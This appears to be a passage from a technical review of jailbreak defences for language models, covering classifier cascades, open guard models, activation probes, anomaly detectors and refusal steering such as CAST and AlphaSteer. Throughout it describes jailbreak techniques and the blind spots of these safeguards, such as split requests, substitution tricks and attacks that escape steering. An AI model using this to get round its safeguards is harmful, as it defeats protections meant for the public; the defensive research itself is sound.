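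The test is also more informative about the prompt classifier than about the answer classifier, which is given only the answers, because new ways of asking can lead to familiar answers. The answer classifier performed better on the held-out attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these attacks often made the model less capable and that its odd answers were easier to flag.

Despite these limits, the test shows that training data mattered. Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, given only instructions or 32 examples, protected the system less well than fine-tuned classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Robustness increased with classifier size and the amount of training data. Larger prompt classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks.

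### Whether new attacks reuse old skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of existing skills, such as giving the model a role, hiding a word or splitting up a request. That would be one reason a classifier trained on known techniques might catch new attacks.

To test this, the researchers collected 32 papers on attacks published over two years. They used language models to extract the skills in each attack, then merged overlapping skills into a smaller dictionary. They then tried to reconstruct later attacks from the skills in earlier ones. A few earlier skills could account for much of a later attack, and the reconstructions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

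Models trained on varied combinations of skills resisted unseen attacks better, including attacks spread over several turns, without refusing many more harmless requests. Adding more examples without covering more skills was not enough. This was safety training for the model itself, so the result doesn't directly show that the same approach would work for a separate classifier.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports that step. They held the training data at a quarter of the usual amount while increasing the number of transformations, and robustness generally improved.

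*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) provides more evidence that training on related attacks helps classifiers detect unseen ones. The researchers repeatedly removed one type of jailbreak from the training data, trained a classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing type. The classifiers detected three types almost perfectly because those types belonged to a larger group whose other members were still in the training data. This fits the recombination hypothesis, but it also means the three types were not very new.

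An important weakness of the hypothesis is that it is easier to break an attack into familiar parts after someone has invented it than to predict which parts an attacker will combine. A description as broad as "hides the request" would also fit almost any attack without helping a classifier detect it.

A defence may not need many attack examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that selects and rescales parts of the guarded model's attention mechanism, which controls how the model relates tokens. After training on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and optimised suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. This defence changes how the guarded model itself processes a request, so a separate classifier may need more attack examples to recognise disguised requests.

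These results suggest that a developer should first generate a wide range of plain examples of harm, then add many different skills and combinations of skills instead of thousands of variations on a few popular attacks. The developer should also keep some skills out of training, because there is otherwise no way to check whether the classifier can handle a skill it has not learned.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

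More varied training data will not help if a classifier checks only the prompt or only the answer. Suppose a user tells the model to call a stop sign "the sunflower" and then asks how to cut one down without attracting attention. The answer alone would look like slightly odd gardening advice. A classifier that checks only the prompt may catch the substitution, but the user can make this harder by spreading the instructions through a long, otherwise harmless document.

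Using both classifiers helps because they make different mistakes. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. But neither classifier could connect an innocent-looking prompt with an innocent-looking answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this.

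Such attacks often make the model less useful to the attacker. In tests with two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference is concerning because it suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

The exchange classifier closes the gap by evaluating the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in small batches of tokens, storing earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing the conversation each time. In the stop-sign example, it would have both the definition of "sunflower" and the advice on cutting one down. Attacks that scatter a request also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it begins to answer.

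Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing prompt classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer, so they did not need a new training method. Red-teamers then found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they had with separate prompt and answer classifiers. However, the system cost 50% more to run, because the larger prompt classifier now had to process the answers as well, which a smaller model had done before.

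An exchange classifier can still miss someone who asks for parts of a harmful process in separate conversations, because each exchange can be harmless by itself. Catching this requires monitoring across a user's conversations.

### Cutting the cost with two stages

Most conversations are harmless, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade runs a low-compute classifier on every exchange and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

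In the cascade built by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cost, compared with running the second classifier on everything, is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of that (0.33 of 0.43) because it has to process every exchange.

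Further savings have to come mainly from a cheaper first stage. Escalating only 5% of traffic would reduce the total cost from 43% to 38%, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce it to 27%. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, and Anthropic estimates that the resulting system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

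The researchers also report that the original cascade used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier exchange classifier, but only part of this reduction came from using two stages. Their updated second-stage classifier already used three times less compute by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The calculation above implies a factor of 2.3, but the published figures are approximate, so a difference of this size isn't surprising. A developer who adds a first stage to an existing classifier therefore shouldn't expect to reduce compute by 80%.

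A cascade can also be weaker against new attacks than its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming would reach the second classifier, but a smaller share of unseen attacks may reach it. If the first stage flags 99% of known attacks but only 70% of a new type, the cascade can block at most 70% of the new type, even with a perfect second classifier. Developers should therefore test the first stage separately on unseen attacks.

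### Open guard models

Developers without the resources to train a classifier can download one. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and other researchers and companies followed with AegisGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 can also judge images, although *ProGuard* (2025) notes that such guards still have categories and training data designed mainly for text.

Open guard models usually cover a broad range of harms, such as violence, fraud and hate speech, with definitions their makers chose in advance. Anthropic's classifiers cover a few severe harms in much more detail. An open guard model also gives attackers an advantage, since they can download it and test prompts against it privately.

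Many open guards judge only complete answers, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that labels every token safe, unsafe or controversial, with one component for the prompt and another for the answer. A guard that wasn't trained to judge partial answers can perform worse when used this way. *ADTGuard* (2026), which promotes a competing method, reports that Llama Guard 4's score on one dataset fell from 92% on complete answers to 85% when it judged them as they appeared. On another dataset, its score fell from 84% to 74%.

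These scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a guard flags 80 of 100 harmful prompts and also flags 20 harmless ones, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 80%.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, show how much a guard's score can depend on its training data. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the best case for a prompt being harmless and the best case for it being harmful, then decides between them. They trained three versions on different public datasets and tested each on all three:

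| Training data | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9% | 89.1% | 68.0% |
| ToxicChat | 78.9% | 73.4% | 82.3% |

On every test set, the version trained on matching data did best, and the others scored 5 to 16 points lower. This comparison tests distribution shift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unseen attacks, because the datasets also differ in their subjects and in what their labellers considered harmful. ARBITER generally handled the shift better than rival guards trained on the same data, so the drop is not limited to weak models.

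The same comparison includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed to detect attack techniques instead of harmful subjects. The larger version scored only 8.5% on AEGIS 2.0, where many harmful prompts are not jailbreaks and so fall outside its purpose. It would provide very little protection as a general filter for harmful requests.

### Guards that read a policy

Some newer guards take written rules as part of their input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models that read a developer's policy, reason about whether a text violates it and return a label. The main practical difference from a constitution is that the developer can edit the policy and use the new version immediately. Sharma and colleagues use their constitution to create training data, so changing its rules means training the classifier again.

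OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when developers have too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks.

Speed is a serious problem for guards that write out their reasoning. *LPG* (2026) measured such guards as more than ten times slower than its own approach, in which the model reasons in a few internal steps without putting them into words. A guard that needs seconds to reach a verdict may suit the second stage of a cascade, but it is too slow to check every token.

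More recent systems are designed to read policies faster or more flexibly. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant rules from a tree of policies, then judges the text using only those rules. Both steps together take 240 milliseconds on average. The system selects the right policy about 93% of the time, so in the remaining cases it may judge the text by the wrong rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) checks records of an AI agent's behaviour and identifies the rules the agent broke. It keeps the policy separate from the record and marks the record as untrusted, since an attacker may have written part of it.

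Accuracy varies widely with the rules. AdaGuard's mid-sized model was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general-purpose models and five policy-reading guards and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy introduced a new concept. Checking each rule separately takes more computing but helped, so developers should keep their rules independent where they can.

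Being able to change a classifier's rules quickly is useful when a developer discovers a new harm, but it helps less when an attacker finds a new way to disguise a harmful request. If the classifier cannot decode the request, a more precise description of the forbidden subject will not help it recognize that subject.

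## Detecting attacks from the model's internal activations

A separate classifier has to interpret a disguised request on its own. The guarded model must also interpret the request to answer it usefully, and a probe reads the activations this produces. A probe might therefore catch an encoded request that a weaker guard cannot decode. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. But probes also learn from examples, so they can pick up shortcuts just as text classifiers do.

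### How a linear probe works

Let x₁ to xₙ be a token's activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns their weighted sum, plus a constant b, into a probability of harm:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The total, z, is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, −1 and 2, and a constant of −1, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.95.

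To train the probe, a developer runs the guarded model on labelled examples, saves its activations and adjusts the probe's weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The guarded model doesn't change. The probe's weights fit only that model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe.

The guarded model already computes its activations, so a probe only adds the computation of a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Probes can also run during generation instead of after it. In tests reported in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes took under 1 millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500. The main restriction is that a company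 renting a model through an ordinary API usually cannot see the model's activations.

### Training a probe to follow an answer

A probe that scores an answer at every token as the model generates it can give a single odd token a very high score by chance. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the logits of neighbouring tokens. If four consecutive tokens have logits of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third token alone gets a score of 0.99, enough to stop the answer at almost any threshold. The mean of the four logits is −1, which gives a score of 0.27. A harmful passage would have high logits across many tokens, so its average would stay high.

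The researchers used a window of 16 tokens in training. At inference time, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average and requires storing only one number.

They also changed the loss. As the previous section explained, ordinary training pushes a classifier to give a harmless opening a middling score if some answers that begin that way turn out harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t:

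weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all scored tokens s

loss = Σ weightₜ × BCE(y, pₜ), summed over all scored tokens t

Here pₜ is the probability corresponding to z̄ₜ. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens, and the researchers set it to 1.

Consider an exchange with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 2. The last token gets 98.7% of the weight. The loss depends on whether the exchange is really harmful:

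| | Equal weights | Weights that favour high scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchange | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless exchange | 0.74 | 2.10 |

Equal weights heavily penalize the probe for giving the opening of a harmful exchange a low score, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. The new weights almost remove that penalty. They also penalize false alarms in harmless exchanges much more, which makes sense because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

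Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. Averaging and reweighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most, to about 1.4%. The probe nearly matched a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

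None of the red-teamers in this test had contributed exchanges to the classifiers' training data. But different people can use the same methods, so the test held out people instead of attack types. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, so the attacks' true success rate may be higher.

Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than either did alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The two text classifiers tended to rank attacks similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more. This difference is useful against new attacks, since an attack that gets past a text classifier may still produce suspicious activations. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

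In Anthropic's production version, the probe is the first stage of the cascade described earlier. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The expected number would have been 1.7 at the rate for the previous cascade, which had no probe, so this isn't clear evidence of greater robustness. It suggests that the probe cut computation by a factor of eight without making the system noticeably weaker.

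### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A detector that reads a whole prompt has to combine many token scores into one, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean, which works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a long harmless document. If ten harmful tokens have logits of 5 and 990 harmless ones have logits of −3, the mean is −2.92 and the prompt's score is only 0.05.

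Taking the highest logit would catch this request but cause false alarms in long texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights add up to 1, so a long document can still dilute the signal from a short request. To limit this, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind selected a probe that calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

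They trained their probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and conversations of several turns. The tests added very long prompts filled out with computer code, existing jailbreaks, and harmful requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models that received written instructions for classifying prompts:

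| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
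| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Mean pooling made the linear probe almost useless on long attacks. Using the highest moving average instead fixed this, but it flagged more than an eighth of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe handled long prompts much better, even though it wasn't trained on them. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

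Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. It also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, though its training data included them. Its overall error was only 2.6% because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting suits a service where attacks are rare, but the overall error is a poor guide to how well the probe detects new attacks.

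The choice of probe design affected test error more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which typically reduced test error by 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that use maximum scores.

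One of the researchers' probes had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't support their claim that it outperforms all the language model classifiers. Probes are much cheaper, though, and can be combined with a prompted classifier. When the selected probe sent its uncertain cases (about 8% of prompts) to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. The researchers report that such a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlap at most settings. They conclude that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language model classifiers.

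### Whether probes detect harm or wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes do poorly on data unlike their training data because they mostly learn surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations at the last layer, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

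They then tested the probes on other collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another. Because it flagged harmless prompts more often, lowering the threshold would probably not have helped much. The HarmBench requests were not specially disguised, so the probe failed even without a jailbreak.

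To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used a language model to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. After the language model paraphrased these rewrites to remove the original phrasing, the probe flagged 4% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

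A simple classifier based on word counts also scored above 95% on most of the original datasets. This shows that wording was enough to tell the harmful and harmless prompts apart, but not that the probes relied on it. The bread experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the content and the phrasing separately.

Despite these results, activations may still contain usable information about harm. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, which did little to discourage it from relying on differences in style. Probes trained on more varied data, or on activations from other layers, might learn something different.

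Some probes transfer to new types of attack. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on one of six types of prompt injection and tested them on the other five. The probes almost always scored attacks higher than harmless inputs, whichever type they were trained on. But the experiment used only one model, Qwen3-8B, and attacks that were not adapted to the probes. All six types also insert instructions into other material, so probes may generalise between them more easily than between role play and encoding.

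David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to give the probe better activations to read. Their system adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to label the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers the user.

They tested this on 13 datasets and three models, leaving one dataset out of training each time. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where AUC was already high.

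Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, gave about the same AUC as naming the real classes. But the labels mattered at a false positive rate of 1%. On Llama, the probe then caught an average of 31% of attacks without the instruction, 51% with the real labels and 22% with "A" and "B".

In Gemma, the instruction seems to help by making the activations for different attacks more alike. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin calculated the direction in activation space from the average harmless prompt to the average malicious one. Adding the instruction raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 to 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so a direction learned from some sources also detected attacks from others.

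Despite these gains, the probe on Qwen still missed nearly all attacks in one prompt injection dataset at a 1% false positive rate. It caught only 0.5% of them with the instruction, down from 15% without it, even though its AUC with the instruction was 90%. Leaving out a dataset is also an easier test than leaving out an attack type, since other prompt injection datasets remained in training. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm itself.

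Comparing the two studies suggests how much training data matters. Both tested linear probes on a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 15% and 42% of AdvBench, depending on their training data, and 6% and 14% of harmless prompts from an unseen collection. David and Fomin's probe, trained on many datasets and without the added instruction, flagged 78% of AdvBench and only 1% of harmless prompts, but it caught only 24% of HarmBench. The experiments differ in other ways, and public datasets can overlap, so AdvBench may not have been equally new to both.

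### Reading the prompt or the answer

A probe on the prompt's activations can block a request before the model writes anything. A probe on the answer's activations acts later but has more evidence, since the model may have begun to reassemble a harmful request from scattered pieces. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that combines activations from several layers and updates its scores at every token. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) is designed to predict harm before it appears in the text.

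These systems also need a way to combine scores over time. *TRACE* (2026) uses a detector whose cumulative risk score cannot fall as the answer continues, and compares it with Kelp. Kelp's token scores can fall, so its streaming score is the highest token score so far.

A probe that reads activations during the answer may still base its score on the prompt alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that in typical datasets, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A guard can therefore score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. The paper's warning is about separate guards, but a probe could take the same shortcut because activations during the answer also carry information about the prompt. A developer can check for this by pairing each harmful prompt with both a refusal and a harmful answer. If the probe gives both the same score, it is judging the prompt.

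Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed reading the first few tokens of the answer to catch attacks that checks on the prompt miss. In a later note, Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, including those for this method. The paper's theoretical argument, which does not depend on these results, is that a detector that acts only when activations at one layer look different from a harmless reference will miss any attack that makes them look similar.

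This is true almost by definition and applies during the answer as well as before it, so it is no reason to expect probes to do better when they run during the answer. The red teaming by Cunningham and colleagues is stronger evidence that such probes can work, but it tested a whole system, so we can't tell from it how much reading the answer helped.

### Why the best layer in training may fail on new attacks

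Developers often choose the layer where a probe scores best on their training data. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) split its training set into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. It chose the layer with the highest average accuracy. This tests the probe on new prompts, but a random split usually puts the same attack types in every part, so the probe isn't tested on new types.

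When probes score near-perfectly in training, the choice of layer is also partly chance. Suppose a probe on layer 8 classifies 398 of 400 validation prompts correctly and one on layer 16 classifies 396 correctly. The developer picks layer 8 because of two prompts. If that probe relies on topic while the other detects harm, it will do much worse than the other when attackers change topic.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 93%, while a probe on layer 8 reached only 64%. Yet the layer 8 probe could distinguish two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 87%, so it was largely detecting topics. It could have scored well on any dataset in which harmful and harmless prompts had different subjects. Attackers can also optimise inputs to evade a probe, even one that detects plain harmful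 requests well.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), by contrast, found that jailbreaks were already easy to separate in early layers. But its 200 test prompts came from a collection that also supplied jailbreaks for its training dataset, and none were optimised attacks. The separation may reflect the format of popular jailbreaks, which would not necessarily help detect a new type of attack.

A probe's performance can differ even between two late layers. In David and Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, one Gemma probe had an AUC of 91% at layer 47 and 96% at layer 40. With the added classification instruction, the gap shrank to less than two points.

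Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading every layer, which also avoids having to choose one. A developer who has to choose is better off comparing layers on attack types left out of training, then using yet other types for the final test. If the same types are used for both, the final result will be too optimistic because the developer will have chosen the layer that happened to suit the test.

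### Looking for departures from normal activations

The probes above learn from both harmful and harmless text. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activations look like and flags departures from them. In principle, it can catch a new attack without training on earlier ones.

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, follows a prompt through all the layers of the guarded model. It compares the prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. For example, if the two closest references are harmful and the third is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3.

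Each prompt gets one rank per layer. In a simplified example, a harmless prompt might have ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1, while a jailbreak might have ranks of 2, 9, 30 and 3 because it resembles harmful requests in the middle layers and harmless ones later. An isolation forest algorithm learns the normal patterns by repeatedly splitting the data at random. Unusual patterns take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher anomaly scores.

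Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten attacks and four models. Its average AUC was 94%, and it had the best result in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. Its performance also varied less between attacks than that of the supervised detectors. The detector worked better with only the later half of the layers than with only the earlier half, and it worked best with all of them.

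The attacks were new to the detector, but their subjects were not entirely new, because the researchers built the attacks from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful prompts in the reference bank. When they tried different sources for the bank on Llama 2, average AUC was 88%. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests FrameShield, an anomaly detector, on harmful goals absent from its calibration data. In most cases, FrameShield did nearly as well on these as on familiar goals. This is encouraging for detecting attacks on new subjects, but it is weaker evidence that the detector can handle new methods of disguise.

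Unusual but harmless prompts are a particular problem for this approach because the detector flags prompts for being unusual. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Their detector flagged only 2% of these, compared with 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. But a quarter of the harmless reference bank consisted of such prompts, drawn from the same benchmark as the test, so the detector had learned to treat this kind of prompt as normal.

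Supervised detectors also mistake some of these harmless prompts for attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested one such detector, HSF, which flagged 32% of them. Adding similar prompts, labelled harmless, to HSF's training data reduced this to 27%, but HSF then detected only 23% of attacks, down from 38%.

The result for dangerous-sounding prompts may not carry over to other unusual ones, such as a page of chess notation or a question in a language absent from the reference bank. A developer would need to add examples of each kind to the bank and test the detector on other examples. Even the 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts is too high for automatic blocking in a large service. The detector would flag 50,000 of every million harmless prompts, while Anthropic's production system flagged about 500 per million requests of all kinds.

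## Steering activations and restricting token choice

A detector only flags suspected attacks, so its developer still has to decide how to respond. The developer can steer the guarded model towards a refusal or influence its choice of tokens.

### The refusal direction

Most steering defences build on the difference between two average activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after each instruction. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

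Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose two harmless prompts have activations of (2, 0) and (4, 0), and two harmful ones have (2, 4) and (4, 4). The refusal vector r is the difference between the averages:

r = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4)

To steer the model, a developer adds this vector to an activation h during generation, multiplied by a strength λ:

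h′ = h + λr

A jailbreak with an activation of (5, 1) might look harmless enough for the model to answer. Steering with a strength of 1 moves the activation to (5, 5), where the model would probably refuse.

Arditi and colleagues calculated a vector for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. They tested 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction from the activations made them answer harmful ones. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal. The second result also exposes a weakness of open models, because anyone who runs one can remove the direction. They also found that optimised suffixes suppress the direction, which suggests that adding it back would counter them.

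*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each rather than a single direction for all of them. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same tradeoff between wanted and unwanted refusals, so a developer probably can't escape it by finding a better direction.

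The tradeoff arises because steering moves every prompt by the same vector. In the example above, the harmless prompt at (4, 0) moves to (4, 4), where one of the harmful prompts was. When Arditi and colleagues asked a steered Gemma model for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of refusal steering on a later model, Gemma 2 9B. Adding a refusal vector for every prompt made the model refuse 99% of jailbreaks. But it answered only 6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 82%, and solved none of the maths problems in the test.

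### Steering only when a condition is met

An obvious remedy is to add the vector only to suspicious prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call their version CAST. It uses a second vector, c, which represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests. CAST measures how closely an activation lines up with c:

similarity = cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c

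If the similarity passes a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

Suppose c is (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.5. A plainly harmful request at (3, 4) has a projection of (0, 4) and a similarity of 0.8, so CAST steers it. The jailbreak at (5, 1) has a similarity of 0.2, so CAST does not steer it, even though the refusal vector would have made the model refuse.

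To find c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 90 prompts in each of 45 categories of harm (4,050 in total) and paired each prompt with an ordinary instruction. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. Developers can also combine conditions in rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or adult content".

The condition is a detector, which a developer could replace with a probe. Either way, conditional steering fails when the detector misses an attack. Sheng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested CAST on Qwen 2.5 7B. CAST raised the model's refusal rate on optimised-suffix attacks from 22% to 96%. But the rate stayed at 25% for AIM, a handwritten prompt that tells the model to ignore ethics, probably because the condition didn't trigger.

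In the same tests, CAST reduced maths scores to zero on all three models. Sheng and colleagues think the condition misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts. They were comparing CAST with their own method, and different harmless examples might have prevented this failure. Even so, the condition also missed AIM, so it was not detecting harm well.

CAST can also refuse every request outside a permitted subject, such as legal advice. In a specialised product, this might work better against new attacks because it would refuse unfamiliar prompts by default. An attacker could still try to disguise a harmful request as a legal question.

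### AlphaSteer and the directions it ignores

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues developed, has no threshold. It calculates a different push for each activation, using a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. To build the matrix, Sheng and colleagues first find the directions in which harmless activations are close to zero and discard the rest. They then use linear regression to find the map that best turns what remains of each harmful activation into the refusal vector.

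In the two-dimensional example, harmless activations lie on the x-axis, so the first step discards x and keeps y. Both harmful prompts have a y of 4, and the refusal vector is (0, 4), so the regression gives:

Δ(x, y) = (0, y)

The harmless prompt at (4, 0) gets no push, as intended. A plainly harmful prompt at (4, 4) gets the full push of (0, 4). The jailbreak at (5, 1) gets only (0, 1), a quarter of that, which may not be enough.

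A new attack at (9, 0) gets no push, even though it is far from every harmless prompt in the example. The map is linear, so if it gives zero at (3, 0), it must also give zero at (9, 0). A new attack can therefore escape steering without resembling a harmless prompt, as long as it differs from harmless prompts only along directions that AlphaSteer has discarded.

Sheng and colleagues typically keep 60% of the directions. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the method would discard about 1,640 directions. A real attack is unlikely to lie entirely within the discarded directions, but the more of it that does, the weaker the steering becomes.

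AlphaSteer did well in its developers' tests, which applied seven types of attack to 100 harmful questions. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Defence | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless but dangerous-sounding questions answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| CAST | 81% | 90% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |

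With AlphaSteer, Qwen and Gemma refused 97% and 98% of attacks. AlphaSteer took 90 seconds to build, while fine-tuning Llama to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data and stopped only 69% of attacks. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on ciphers, where Llama still failed to refuse 37% of attacks.

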